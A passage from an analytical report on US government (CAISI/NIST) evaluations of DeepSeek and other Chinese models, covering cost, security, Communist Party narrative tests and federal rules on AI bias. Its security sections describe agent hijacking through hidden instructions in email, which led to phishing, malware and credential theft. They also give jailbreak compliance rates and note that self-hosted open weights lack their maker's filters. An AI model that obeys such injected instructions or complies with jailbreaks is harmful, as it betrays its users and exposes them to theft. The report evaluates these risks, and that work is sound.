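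Both entries are on the leaderboard's cost frontier, meaning no other agent listed there got a better score for less money. This suggests that V3.1 was good value for some kinds of work. It doesn't contradict CAISI, because the leaderboard covers a single benchmark and CAISI reported an average over 13.

Hosts can charge very different prices for the same model because the quality of service varies. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, explained in its analysis of DeepSeek's pricing that a host can reach almost any price per token by making users wait longer, delivering text more slowly or shortening the context window, the amount of text the model can process at once. CAISI did consider service quality. Ticong reports an average response time of 1.7 seconds for DeepSeek against 1.2 for the leading American models, and a context window of 64,000 tokens. But these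 figures apply to one way of running the model, and another host with more hardware could improve them without changing the weights.

CAISI's cost finding is best read as a comparison of one pair of models at September 2025 prices. Read that way, it seems sound, and useful to anyone who had assumed that DeepSeek must be the cheap option. It is weak as a claim about American and Chinese models in general, and in May 2026 CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks.

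### Agents that follow a stranger's instructions

An AI agent carries out tasks with software, such as reading and answering a user's email. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. If an incoming email contains hidden instructions to send the user's passwords to some address, a vulnerable agent may follow them as though they came from the user. CAISI tested this in a simulated environment, where hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on login credentials.

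NIST reported that agents based on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow such instructions. Of DeepSeek's models, this was the choice most favorable to the company. The rates for particular attacks also point to a serious weakness. R1 tried to steal two-factor login codes in 37 percent of tests, and V3.1 wrote phishing emails in 48 percent. A company that gave such an agent access to its staff's email would be taking a real risk, whatever the rates for American models.

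When the American rate is close to zero, a small change in it greatly changes the ratio. A DeepSeek rate of 36 percent is 12 times an American rate of 3 percent but 36 times a rate of 1 percent, though the risk to a user of DeepSeek's model would be the same. The 33-point gap for login codes is therefore more informative than a multiple.

"American frontier models" in this comparison means GPT-5 and Opus 4, both closed. CAISI also tested the American open-weight model gpt-oss, which according to the report "matched or exceeded" the robustness of all the DeepSeek models, a much weaker result than being 12 times better. NIST left this out of the press release, although it would have been the most relevant result in the section for a developer who had decided to run an open-weight model. It also partly supports Hartford's suspicion that the gap has something to do with open models in general,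 although he believed that CAISI hadn't looked into this.

Earlier work by the same office shows that hijacking rates depend heavily on the attack. An upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, but the success rate rose sharply once testers wrote new attacks for that model, according to NIST. It concluded that evaluations have to adapt to the system under test. If CAISI's attacks in 2025 happened to suit DeepSeek's models better than GPT-5 or Opus 4, the 12-fold ratio overstates the difference. The ratio would also be too high if OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models against attacks that CAISI reused, because a model can learn to resist a familiar attack and remain open to new ones.

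American models also differ widely in how well they resist hijacking, so choosing an American model over DeepSeek does not ensure protection. In 2026, NIST repeated its finding about DeepSeek while presenting the results of a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent for one Anthropic model to 8.5 percent for one Google model.

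### Requests that a model should refuse

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get forbidden help from the model, whereas in a hijacking the user is the victim. CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique to ask the models for help with plainly malicious requests in areas such as hacking, cybercrime and harmful biology. R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of the requests, and the American reference models with 8 percent. Ticong gives ranges of 95 to 100 percent for DeepSeek and 5 to 12 percent for the American models in tests with public jailbreak prompts.

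Others had found the same weakness months before Lutnick gave CAISI its new duties. In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on R1, and it blocked none of them, as Fortune (2025) reported. If R1 normally refused more than about 6 percent of such prompts, it would have been unlikely to fail on all 50. Several security firms published similar findings that week, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025), although American models were also susceptible to some of the attacks. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results, but it had no need to please the Commerce Department, which had not yet asked for such a finding.

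The best confirmation comes from DeepSeek's own tests, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2 percent of the test questions in their plain form and to 85.9 percent when a jailbreak accompanied them. When DeepSeek added its risk control system, a separate filter that screens the model's inputs and outputs, R1 rejected 79.8 percent of the jailbreak prompts. DeepSeek noted that its open models lack this protection when people run them on their own machines, and it advised developers to add comparable filters.

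CAISI's 94 percent is realistic for a company that downloads the weights and puts them straight into a product, but it is probably far too high for someone using DeepSeek's hosted service. GPT-5 and Opus 4 probably had filters around them during the tests, so part of the 86-point gap may be the difference between a bare model and a filtered one.

The lack of its maker's filters can't fully explain DeepSeek's weakness, because gpt-oss also runs without such filters. CAISI found that the DeepSeek models helped with a majority of the malicious requests, while gpt-oss and the closed American models did not. Hartford disagrees and calls gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak", but he offers no figures. Both may be right, since a model can resist one common technique and fail against a cleverer one. Hartford also attributes DeepSeek's weakness to lower spending on safety training, which is consistent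 with CAISI's measurement and may well be the cause. Ticong reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University have since produced a version of R1 that Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats, so Chinese developers evidently regarded the problem as real and fixable.

It is less clear how much a jailbreak score matters for an open-weight model. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, as Hartford does, and doesn't need a jailbreak. In July 2026 CAISI acknowledged that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. That applies to gpt-oss as much as to DeepSeek. The 94 percent figure mainly matters to businesses whose customers might misuse a chatbot. A determined criminal with good hardware could use any capable open-weight model, and its country of origin would make little difference.

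### What downloading a model exposes a user to

Hartford's main criticism is that NIST mixed up different ways of using DeepSeek. The company's app sends users' questions to servers in China. People who download the weights and run them on their own computers send nothing to anyone, and people who use an American hosting company have to trust that company. Hartford complains that NIST counted downloads and warned about national security in the same text.

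He is right that a downloaded model can't send data to Beijing by itself, and he invites readers to check by watching their network traffic. CAISI ran the weights itself, so its test could not have shown otherwise. The evaluation therefore has no bearing on the worries in the August letter to Lutnick, in which the lawmakers cited reports that DeepSeek shares user information with China's surveillance apparatus. Investigating those reports would mean examining the company's servers and contracts.

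Hartford's rebuttal is aimed largely at claims that spread online after the report came out. NIST didn't claim in its release that downloaded models spy on their users. It named hijacking, jailbreaking and censorship as the dangers, and all three remain when people download the model and run it themselves. An agent running in an American data center can follow a malicious email as readily as one running in China.

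His other observation, that CAISI reported no backdoor, hidden malicious code or data theft by the models, matters more for the question of steering. CAISI had instructions from both Lutnick and the Action Plan to look for backdoors, and finding one would have been a political victory for the administration. A testing office willing to invent results could have hinted at something suspicious in the weights, which few readers could check, but CAISI did not.

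A possible exception came seven weeks later, on 20 November, when the American security company CrowdStrike published tests in which DeepSeek's model was more likely to write flawed code if the prompt mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, especially repressed minorities. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that is hawkish on China, presented the study in *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025). The title goes further than the evidence, because tests of this kind can show that certain words are associated with worse code but not that anyone intended it. Training a model to avoid a subject could plausibly worsen its work on nearby tasks without anyone planning that, though the code would be just as insecure for its users.

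Experts disagree about how to judge the risk from open Chinese models. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025), recommends that governments base their decisions on a detailed understanding of how people use the models. By that standard, an average over all users helps little, because a researcher using an offline computer faces very different risks from a ministry with a DeepSeek agent in its mail system. CNAS (2026) recommends that governments focus more on what Chinese systems can do than on how far they trail American ones. Its researchers argue that wide use creates dependence that gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage, even if Beijing takes no action. This case for concern is more careful than the one in NIST's release because it would still hold if DeepSeek caught up with American models.

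### "American AI dominates"

After the main findings, NIST's press release quoted Commerce Secretary Lutnick as saying, "The report is clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." He added that this weakness "isn't just technical" and shows why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", and he credited Trump's AI Action Plan for the evaluation. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, quoted the same statement but also reported cautions from the report itself. CAISI said there that it was not endorsing any model or claiming that one was superior, that its methods had limitations, and that the findings were preliminary.

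CAISI declined to call any model superior, but on the same day the Secretary announced that American AI dominates. He called reliance on foreign AI dangerous, while CAISI had written that the spread of DeepSeek's models "may pose a risk". He also spoke of foreign AI in general, though the only foreign models CAISI had tested were three from DeepSeek.

"Trailing far behind" is easiest to defend for hacking, where GPT-5 solved 34 percentage points more of the exercises. It is debatable for software engineering and a poor description of the benchmarks on which the models were close. Lutnick was a little more precise on X, where he said that DeepSeek was far behind "especially in cyber" and software work, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*. According to that article's headline, the American models won "across 19 different benchmarks",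 although NIST had written "almost every benchmark".

NIST, not Lutnick, made the oddest claim. Its summary said DeepSeek lags behind American models in "performance, cost, security and adoption", yet its key findings include a rise of nearly 1,000 percent in downloads of DeepSeek's models since January. Ticong reports from the evaluation that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many companies' models. That was about 25 percent more than the American open-weight model had in its first month. Daily Security Review adds that, by some measures, modified versions of Chinese models outnumbered those of models from the major American providers combined. DeepSeek may have lagged in total use, since hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, but it seems to have been ahead among open-weight models, the market it competes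 in. Though it doesn't fit a headline about dominance, that was the more useful warning for a government that wanted the world to adopt American AI.

Cabinet secretaries routinely supply quotations for press releases and are not expected to list a study's limitations. Lutnick's statement is quoted under his name, so readers can tell it apart from the measurements, but far more people read a press release than a 69-page technical report. Divyansh Kaushik of the consulting firm Beacon Global Strategies told Axios that Chinese models were "like Huawei on steroids", referring to the Chinese telecommunications company that Washington has tried to keep out of Western networks. Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, hoped the report would win votes for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. The tests, especially the hijacking results, offer some support for such a ban, but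 they equally support banning any other model that is as easy to hijack, which might include gpt-oss.

NIST marked the release as updated on 20 November 2025 without explaining what it had changed. The change may have been as small as a repaired link, and it does not seem to have affected the Secretary's words or the main figures. MLex's *DeepSeek models bring security, censorship risks, US CAISI analysis finds* (2025), published the same day as the release, quotes the Secretary in the same words as the updated page. *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* (Werner, 2025), published two days later, gives the same headline results. As a measurement agency that had just published a politically charged comparison, NIST had good reason to add a short note explaining the change.

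## Testing Chinese models for Communist Party narratives

The AI Action Plan told CAISI to check Chinese models for agreement with the Communist Party, and the September 2025 report on DeepSeek includes such a test. NIST's press release summarized the result in one sentence, saying that DeepSeek's models "echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives" as the American reference models. This test requires more political judgment than the software and hacking tests, because someone has to list the Party's narratives and decide whether each answer repeats one.

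### Earlier tests at the State and Commerce Departments

Other parts of the government tried this before CAISI. Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) is dated 10 July, 13 days before the White House published the plan, and summarizes a Reuters story about a government memo. According to the Reuters text, which The Standard published as *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, State and Commerce Department officials were jointly putting standard lists of questions to AI models in Chinese and English. They recorded whether a model engaged with each question and, if so, how closely its answer matched Beijing's talking points. The models included Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek's R1.

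The Chinese models were significantly more likely than American ones to take Beijing's side, for example on its claims to disputed islands in the South China Sea. On sensitive subjects such as the 1989 crackdown at Tiananmen Square, DeepSeek's model often answered with stock praise of China's commitment to "stability and social harmony". Officials also saw more censorship in each new version of the Chinese models.

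This was unsurprising, since China openly requires its developers to keep models in line with "core socialist values". The Chinese embassy did not address the memo when Reuters asked about it.

The memo is relevant to the question of steering because it shows that the Commerce Department had taken part in a trial run before the White House published the assignment. An official who had seen the trial run could be fairly sure of the result before ordering the test, and would have no need to alter the scores. One State Department official told Reuters that the government might eventually publish its evaluations to raise the alarm about slanted Chinese AI, so part of the government had a use for the findings before CAISI produced any. The findings may still be right, and Beijing's own policy makes that likely.

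### From a question to a score

CAISI's question set for DeepSeek had 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review, and CAISI used it in English and Chinese. It explained the scoring in a later report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of Party talking points that a model agrees with when it answers a question from the set. CAISI also mentions "narrative flags", apparently the talking points that a grader looks for in each answer. If question *i* has *kᵢ* talking points and the answer agrees with *aᵢ* of them, the score over *N* questions is

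score = (100 / *N*) × (*a₁*/*k₁* + *a₂*/*k₂* + … + *a_N*/*k_N*).

Take an invented question, "Who owns the islands in the South China Sea?", with four invented talking points:

1. The islands have belonged to China since ancient times.
2. The international ruling of 2016 against China's claims is void.
3. Outside powers cause the tension in the region.
4. China has never obstructed shipping there.

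Suppose a model answers that several countries claim the islands, that a tribunal rejected China's historical claims in 2016, that Beijing regards the ruling as void, and that interference by outside powers is the main source of tension. Of the four Party narrative points being checked, the answer asserts only the one about outside interference. It reports the claim that the ruling is void as Beijing's opinion without endorsing it, and leaves out the other two. A careful grader would therefore score the question at 25 percent. If the model endorses none of the points on the next three questions, its average over the four is 6.25 percent.

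A hasty grader could also mark the second point because its words appear in the answer. The answer would then score 50 percent, and the average would double. The hardest part of grading is telling whether an answer reports Beijing's position or asserts it as true, and a good answer about China has to mention that position fairly often.

It matters who wrote the questions and who or what graded the answers. The State and Commerce Departments already had question lists in the same two languages CAISI used, and CAISI could plausibly have started from those, but neither NIST's press release nor the Kimi report confirms this. The Kimi report doesn't name the grader either. Two later academic studies of the same subject used American language models as graders. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) graded everything twice, with models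 from Anthropic and OpenAI, to see whether its result depended on the grader. This is a sensible precaution, though it can't catch a mistake that both graders share.

A refusal expresses no agreement with any talking point, so it should score zero unless the grader treats refusals separately. In the Kimi report, CAISI nevertheless labeled the chart as a measure of censorship, on which "higher is more censored". A model that refused to discuss Tiananmen would then look less censored than one that gave a long answer containing a single Party phrase. The State and Commerce officials had avoided this problem by recording engagement separately.

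### The rates behind "four times as many"

The underlying rates are low. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the Party 5 percent of the time in English and 12 percent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 percent for the American models, according to Ticong. That is 1.7 to 2.5 times the American rate in English and four to six times in Chinese. NIST's figure of four times covers DeepSeek's models as a group, and R1-0528, the most censored of them, presumably raised it.

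With only 190 questions, chance could explain part of the gap. If CAISI asked every model all of them in both languages, the standard error of the difference is at most about 2 points in English and 2.6 in Chinese. The English gap of roughly 2.5 points is then too small to prove anything about V3.1. The Chinese gap of roughly 9.5 points is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

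NIST's ratio matches these numbers, but like the 12-fold ratio for hijacking, it omits the underlying rates. In the language where it did worst, the model repeated 12 percent of the talking points CAISI had listed and omitted or contradicted the rest. An American company building an English-language product on V3.1 would have seen a difference of two or three percentage points.

The words "inaccurate and misleading" reflect the judgment of whoever wrote the list of Party positions. The grader only checked whether responses agreed with those positions. If the list included a position that is true, or one on which reasonable people differ, a model would lose points for a defensible answer. The American models' 2 to 3 percent may reflect such items, mistakes by the grader, or real errors about China. Axios reported four times as many inaccurate and misleading "responses", but NIST had counted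 narratives, several of which can appear in one response.

The evidence that the slant is in the model is stronger than the evidence for the ratio. CAISI ran the weights itself, so the slant can't come from a filter on DeepSeek's servers, and someone who downloads the model to avoid those servers still gets it.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and a larger question set

CAISI published its second result on 12 December 2025, this time including percentages in the announcement. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. CAISI had added tests in Spanish and Arabic and found the model minimally censored in both. In Chinese, Kimi was about as censored as R1-0528, which CAISI called the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

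CAISI warned against comparing Kimi's 26 percent with V3.1's 12 percent, because it had enlarged both the set of questions and the list of narrative flags between the two tests. The higher score therefore does not show that Chinese models were getting worse. For example, a model that scored 10 percent on 190 questions and 40 percent on 110 new, more provocative ones would average 21 percent over all 300, even though the model had not changed. Only scores from the same version of the test can be compared, so the chart in the Kimi report shows GPT-5, R1, R1-0528 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B on the new set.

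The Kimi report is also evidence against political steering at the release stage. CAISI wrote that the model is "relatively uncensored" in English, Spanish and Arabic. Someone who wanted to frighten foreign customers away from Chinese models would be unlikely to add Spanish and Arabic to the tests and then report that the Party line barely appears in them. The report's page does not quote the Secretary.

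CAISI's remark about R1-0528 also casts doubt on the memo's claim that censorship grew with every version. If R1-0528 was still the most censored version in December, the newer V3.1 was less censored.

### Outside studies of the same behavior

Researchers with no ties to the Commerce Department have examined Chinese models in at least a dozen ways since early 2025. They agree with CAISI that these models answer differently on subjects that are sensitive in Beijing, but they disagree about how much the language of the question matters and whether the behavior comes from the model weights or the service around them.

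In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused substantially more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, which suggests that Chinese models aren't simply weaker or more cautious overall. Pan and Xu warn that their study is observational and can't show that Chinese regulation caused the pattern.

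Hartford, the developer of uncensored models who attacked the DeepSeek report, finds it unsurprising that a model trained on Chinese data reflects Chinese perspectives, and he does not consider this a security flaw. He may be right about part of the cause. Chinese text on the internet has already been censored, so a model could absorb the Party's version of events without its developer doing anything. But a model can reflect a perspective without refusing questions, and the high rate of refusals looks more like somebody's decision than a side effect of the training data.

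Three studies used designs that would have answered common criticisms of CAISI's test:

- For *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), the researchers wrote 32 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Party and matched each with a Western parallel, such as Tiananmen with the Kent State shootings, or Xinjiang with the internment of Japanese Americans. For 29 of the 32, at least one Chinese model censored the Chinese version and answered the parallel one. A Google model answered all 64 neutrally.
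- For *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers asked 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China and 100 on subjects sensitive in the United States, and measured how far each model departed from the others. DeepSeek-R1 stood out on the Chinese questions in every category. On the American ones no model did.
- For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), the researchers compared four Chinese with four American models on 58 pairs of political and non-political harmful requests of similar severity. They subtracted the difference in refusals on the non-political requests from the difference on the political ones, so that a model that refuses everything gets no credit for political censorship, or blame for it.

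The third design also shows how little can be proved by testing eight models. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight as Chinese, so even the strongest possible result, in which the real labels produce the largest gap, would have a 1 in 70 (1.4 percent) probability of happening by luck. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, which allows only 35 labelings. Its data can support a claim about DeepSeek, but they are weak evidence for one about Chinese AI in general.

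Results for individual DeepSeek versions are consistent. In June, China Media Project (2025) used data from the nonprofit SpeechMap to report that R1-0528 was DeepSeek's most strictly controlled version yet, with more and more template answers in the style of state media. That report came before the Reuters story and CAISI's tests, and CAISI reached the same ranking. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), all six Chinese models failed a ten-point test on Taiwan's sovereignty. R1 scored zero in both Chinese and English, while the older DeepSeek Chat scored five in Chinese. R1's written reasoning included a reminder to convey the "One China principle". The researchers infer that better reasoning brings more thorough censorship, but one pair of models is weak evidence for that.

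#### The language of the question

American models also favor Beijing more in Chinese than in English, so the large difference CAISI found between the two languages does not by itself show that Chinese developers tell their models to flatter Beijing in front of a domestic audience. Fortune (2026) reported on an audit in which graders compared American models' Chinese and English answers to the same prompts. They judged the Chinese answer more favorable to Chinese leaders and institutions in 68.8 percent of cases for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 for GPT-3.5, 84 for GPT-4o and 88.2 for Claude Opus. If language had no effect, the figure would be about 50. A second audit, of 37 countries, found the same tilt in the main languages of other countries with little press freedom.

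The study of vision-language models, which take images as well as text, also found an effect of prompt language. Over 21,708 trials, Chinese prompts produced more framing in line with the state than English prompts in all nine models, including those from outside China. The difference ranged from 3.2 to 26.3 percentage points. Refusals didn't follow this pattern, and several models refused more in English. Pan and Xu, however, found that all the models they tested refused more in Chinese, though language mattered less than the model's country of origin.

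So part of the language gap CAISI measured probably comes from Chinese text in general. This makes it important to compare a Chinese model with an American one in the same language, as the Kimi chart does.

For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, Reporters Without Borders tested three Chinese chatbots with over 100 prompts on about 30 topics. Their answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. The most likely reason it found so little difference between languages is that it tested finished chatbots, with whatever filters the companies add, while CAISI tested the model weights alone.

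#### Weights and services

Other work confirms that DeepSeek's own service adds a layer of censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1 in February and March 2025 with questions in Mandarin on 646 sensitive topics, sent through DeepSeek's paid interface. Some questions returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. A downloaded model does not have this filter, so CAISI, which ran the weights itself, probably understated the censorship that users of DeepSeek's app experience.

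There is also evidence that some of the slant is in the weights. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) isolates a feature in R1 and Qwen3, a recurring pattern in a model's internal activity, that it associates with alignment to the Chinese government. The researchers strengthened and weakened this feature in 17 steps to see how the models' answers to 30 neutrally worded questions changed. *Guided Intelligence*, a study on the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's website, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove what Chinese officials call guidance of public opinion, which goes beyond blocking topics to shaping what people think.

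In the audit with 100 questions on each country, however, the version of R1 that Amazon hosts did not diverge from the other models on Chinese subjects. Amazon may have altered the model or the instructions around it, or the difference may come from how the researchers accessed the two versions. Either way, a buyer can't infer a hosted model's politics from CAISI's score for the weights.

### What a one-sided list can and cannot measure

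Testing models against a list of one government's positions can show whether one model repeats them more often than another. CAISI's results are therefore useful to a purchaser who wants to know whether a Chinese chatbot will tell customers that Taiwan has always been Chinese.

CAISI's list covers only Beijing's positions, so it can't show which of two models is more politically slanted. Suppose model A agrees with 12 percent of Beijing's contested positions and 10 percent of Washington's, while model B agrees with 3 percent of Beijing's and 30 percent of Washington's. B would score four times better on CAISI's test, but a test with both lists would show that B is more slanted toward a government. Hartford complained that CAISI "didn't test U.S. models for U.S. bias", and he is right that the score doesn't rule out a result like B's.

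The outside studies only partly fill the gap. The audit that found no divergence on American subjects compared models with one another, and most of its baseline models came from Western companies, as the researchers acknowledge. If all of them leaned toward Washington's view of some war or trade dispute, none would stand out. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compares the average scores that Chinese models prompted in Chinese and American models prompted in English gave to political figures, without using a list of errors. The difference in scores describes both sides, and neither serves as the correct answer. That design is fairer, but it can't show which side is wrong on the factual questions in CAISI's test, such as whether soldiers killed protesters in 1989.

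The one-sided design has two decent defenses. First, the Action Plan asked for nothing else, and methods for measuring slant in American models belong to a separate dispute about left and right. Second, the two countries differ, because Chinese developers answer to a state that polices what their models say about it. A laboratory with little money could reasonably start with Chinese models.

A list of Washington's positions would also be awkward for CAISI, because its staff would have to write down which of the administration's claims are inaccurate and misleading, then send the report to a Secretary whom the President appointed. NIST staff would probably be reluctant to do this, so nobody would have needed to order them to leave American positions out, and this kind of influence leaves no written record.

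The list also misses things that would count against Chinese models. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), reports how models answered questions about human rights, opposition and minorities in other countries. Kimi switched to Party messages in about one of three answers and DeepSeek in about one of four, sometimes without mentioning the country in the question. A set of questions about China's history, politics and foreign relations would catch little of this, and it would not catch propaganda from elsewhere. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, which Reuters mentioned at the end of its story on the memo, had just begun praising Hitler after its developer changed it, yet it might well have passed a test for Communist Party narratives.

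### No narrative test in the 2026 reports

Neither of CAISI's two long public evaluations of Chinese models in 2026 tests for Communist Party narratives. The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May, lists nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI's stated aims in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) are to assess the model's capabilities, security and safeguards. An appendix to that report describes each benchmark, including the private ones, and none concerns politics. CAISI doesn't explain the omission in either report.

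The V4 report may omit the test for Party narratives because it covers only capability and cost. It also leaves out hijacking and jailbreaks. The GLM-5.2 report is harder to explain this way, because CAISI brought back both kinds of security test and added questions on biology, but still did not test for Party narratives.

The behavior had not gone away. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), published the same month as the GLM-5.2 report, measures how often 19 models comply with requests built on political claims. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of the harmless requests but only 18 percent of those critical of China, a drop of 78 points and the largest of any model. The drop for V4 Pro, which CAISI had tested in April, was 55 points. For ten of the 19 models, compliance dropped by less than 10 points. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the requests critical of China than with the harmless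 ones. Filters on the companies' services, which CAISI's method would have excluded, may explain part of the drop in the Chinese models, but V4 Pro's drop was large enough that CAISI could still have found a substantial effect.

The test's disappearance counts somewhat against the idea of close political control. It was the only test with the Communist Party in its title and had given the administration an easy headline the year before, so a White House that dictated the contents of each report would presumably have kept it. But CAISI may have been told to drop it, perhaps by someone who no longer wanted to provoke Beijing. CAISI may also have run the test and kept the scores inside the government, which the Action Plan allows because it requires publication only "as appropriate", or its staff may have decided that the method wasn't good enough. Neither report explains the omission.

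## Checking American models for ideological bias

CAISI's test for Communist Party narratives used American models only for comparison. Ideological bias in American models is covered by federal purchasing rules, which are based on an order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, the day the White House published the AI Action Plan. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), allows agencies to buy only language models whose developers followed two "Unbiased AI Principles". The agency that buys a model judges whether it complies.

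### Two principles and one named ideology

The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids slanting answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion, the only dogma Trump named) and forbids developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model.

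The order's description of DEI mixes defects that a tester can check with matters of viewpoint. It includes discrimination by race or sex and the distortion of facts about either, and almost anyone would want a model free of both. But it also includes the "incorporation" of concepts like critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model can hardly describe American arguments about race without using those terms, and the order doesn't specify whether describing a concept counts as incorporating it. Brookings, a Washington think tank, asked what freedom from such dogmas means in practice, and presumed that it surely couldn't mean algorithms have to favor discrimination.

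The complaint behind the order had some basis. Trump cited a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures, which matches what Google's Gemini did in early 2024. Google suspended the feature and apologized. Depicting Vikings as the wrong race is an error under the order's first principle, so the government could have objected to those pictures without mentioning ideology.

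The order is also less strict than its title implies. Developers may build in partisan judgments if the user prompts them or can readily see them, and a vendor can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. A model with an openly stated libertarian or socialist outlook might therefore comply, while one with a slight hidden lean would not.

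### What vendors have to show

Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, 120 days to write guidance for agencies, and it took 141. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), dated 11 December, includes the neutrality principle but omits the words "such as DEI", which had been the only example of a forbidden dogma.

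Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things: an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, instructions for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. Large developers already publish the first three, and none of the four is a test of bias.

An agency that wants more assurance, for example because the public will use the model, can ask how the developer trained it, what its filters block, and whether anyone modified it to comply with a foreign government's rules. It can also ask for the results and method of the vendor's own bias tests. OMB gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of a method. There is no common benchmark or pass mark, so two departments could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and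 charge the vendor the cost of removing the model.

Hickok (2026) criticized the memo for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Relying on vendors' documents is certainly a weak way to detect slant, but it also limits how far an official can influence the result, because the department has no score of its own to adjust.

The exemptions are wider than the order's tone suggests. Agencies don't have to apply the requirements to models they obtain under a free open-source license, though OMB wants them to check such models before use. As written, this exemption covers many Chinese models, including ones that CAISI found repeating Chinese Communist Party positions, unless another rule bars them. The memo expires after two years.

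### The purchasing clause of 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, spent most of 2026 turning the principles into contract language. GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), let officials test a vendor's model at any time with their own benchmarks, without having to disclose the questions or the method. OMB had not mentioned this power.

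GSA released a second draft on 17 June. Only the bias provisions became stricter, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's comparison in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). GSA dropped the reference to DEI but listed ways a developer might introduce ideology, from the choice of training data to system prompts. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of this draft, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

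GSA announced the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. The final clause no longer bans embedding "partisan or ideological judgments", according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The vendor must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively.

| Text | What the vendor or agency must do | What counts as ideological | How the government checks |
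|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Agencies buy only models that follow the principles | "Dogmas such as DEI" | Left to OMB; vendors may comply through disclosure |
| OMB memo, December 2025 | Agencies put the principles into contracts | Dogmas, with no example | Vendor's documents; its test results if an agency asks |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Vendor makes "commercial efforts" to comply | Dogmas, with DEI as the example | Government's own benchmarks, which it may keep secret |
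| GSA draft, June 2026 | Vendor must "ensure" compliance | Dogma in general | The same, but GSA reveals a benchmark if it acts against a vendor for bias |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | Vendor makes "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity | "Unsolicited ideological content", undefined | Automated tests by the government; vendor's test methods on request |

The terms in the last row look milder, but the government also gained broader power to suspend models. The June draft allowed it to suspend a model until the vendor fixed the problem, and the final clause allows it to do so "at any time". However, GSA capped what a vendor owes for removing a model at 25 percent of the affected order. The clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature, and GSA still has to take it through formal rulemaking, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract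 Clause* (2026).

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the near disappearance of the principles with "Hallelujah" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought the government should test models for bias but didn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She feared the phrase could be code for content that officials had decided not to tolerate.

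### No documented role for CAISI

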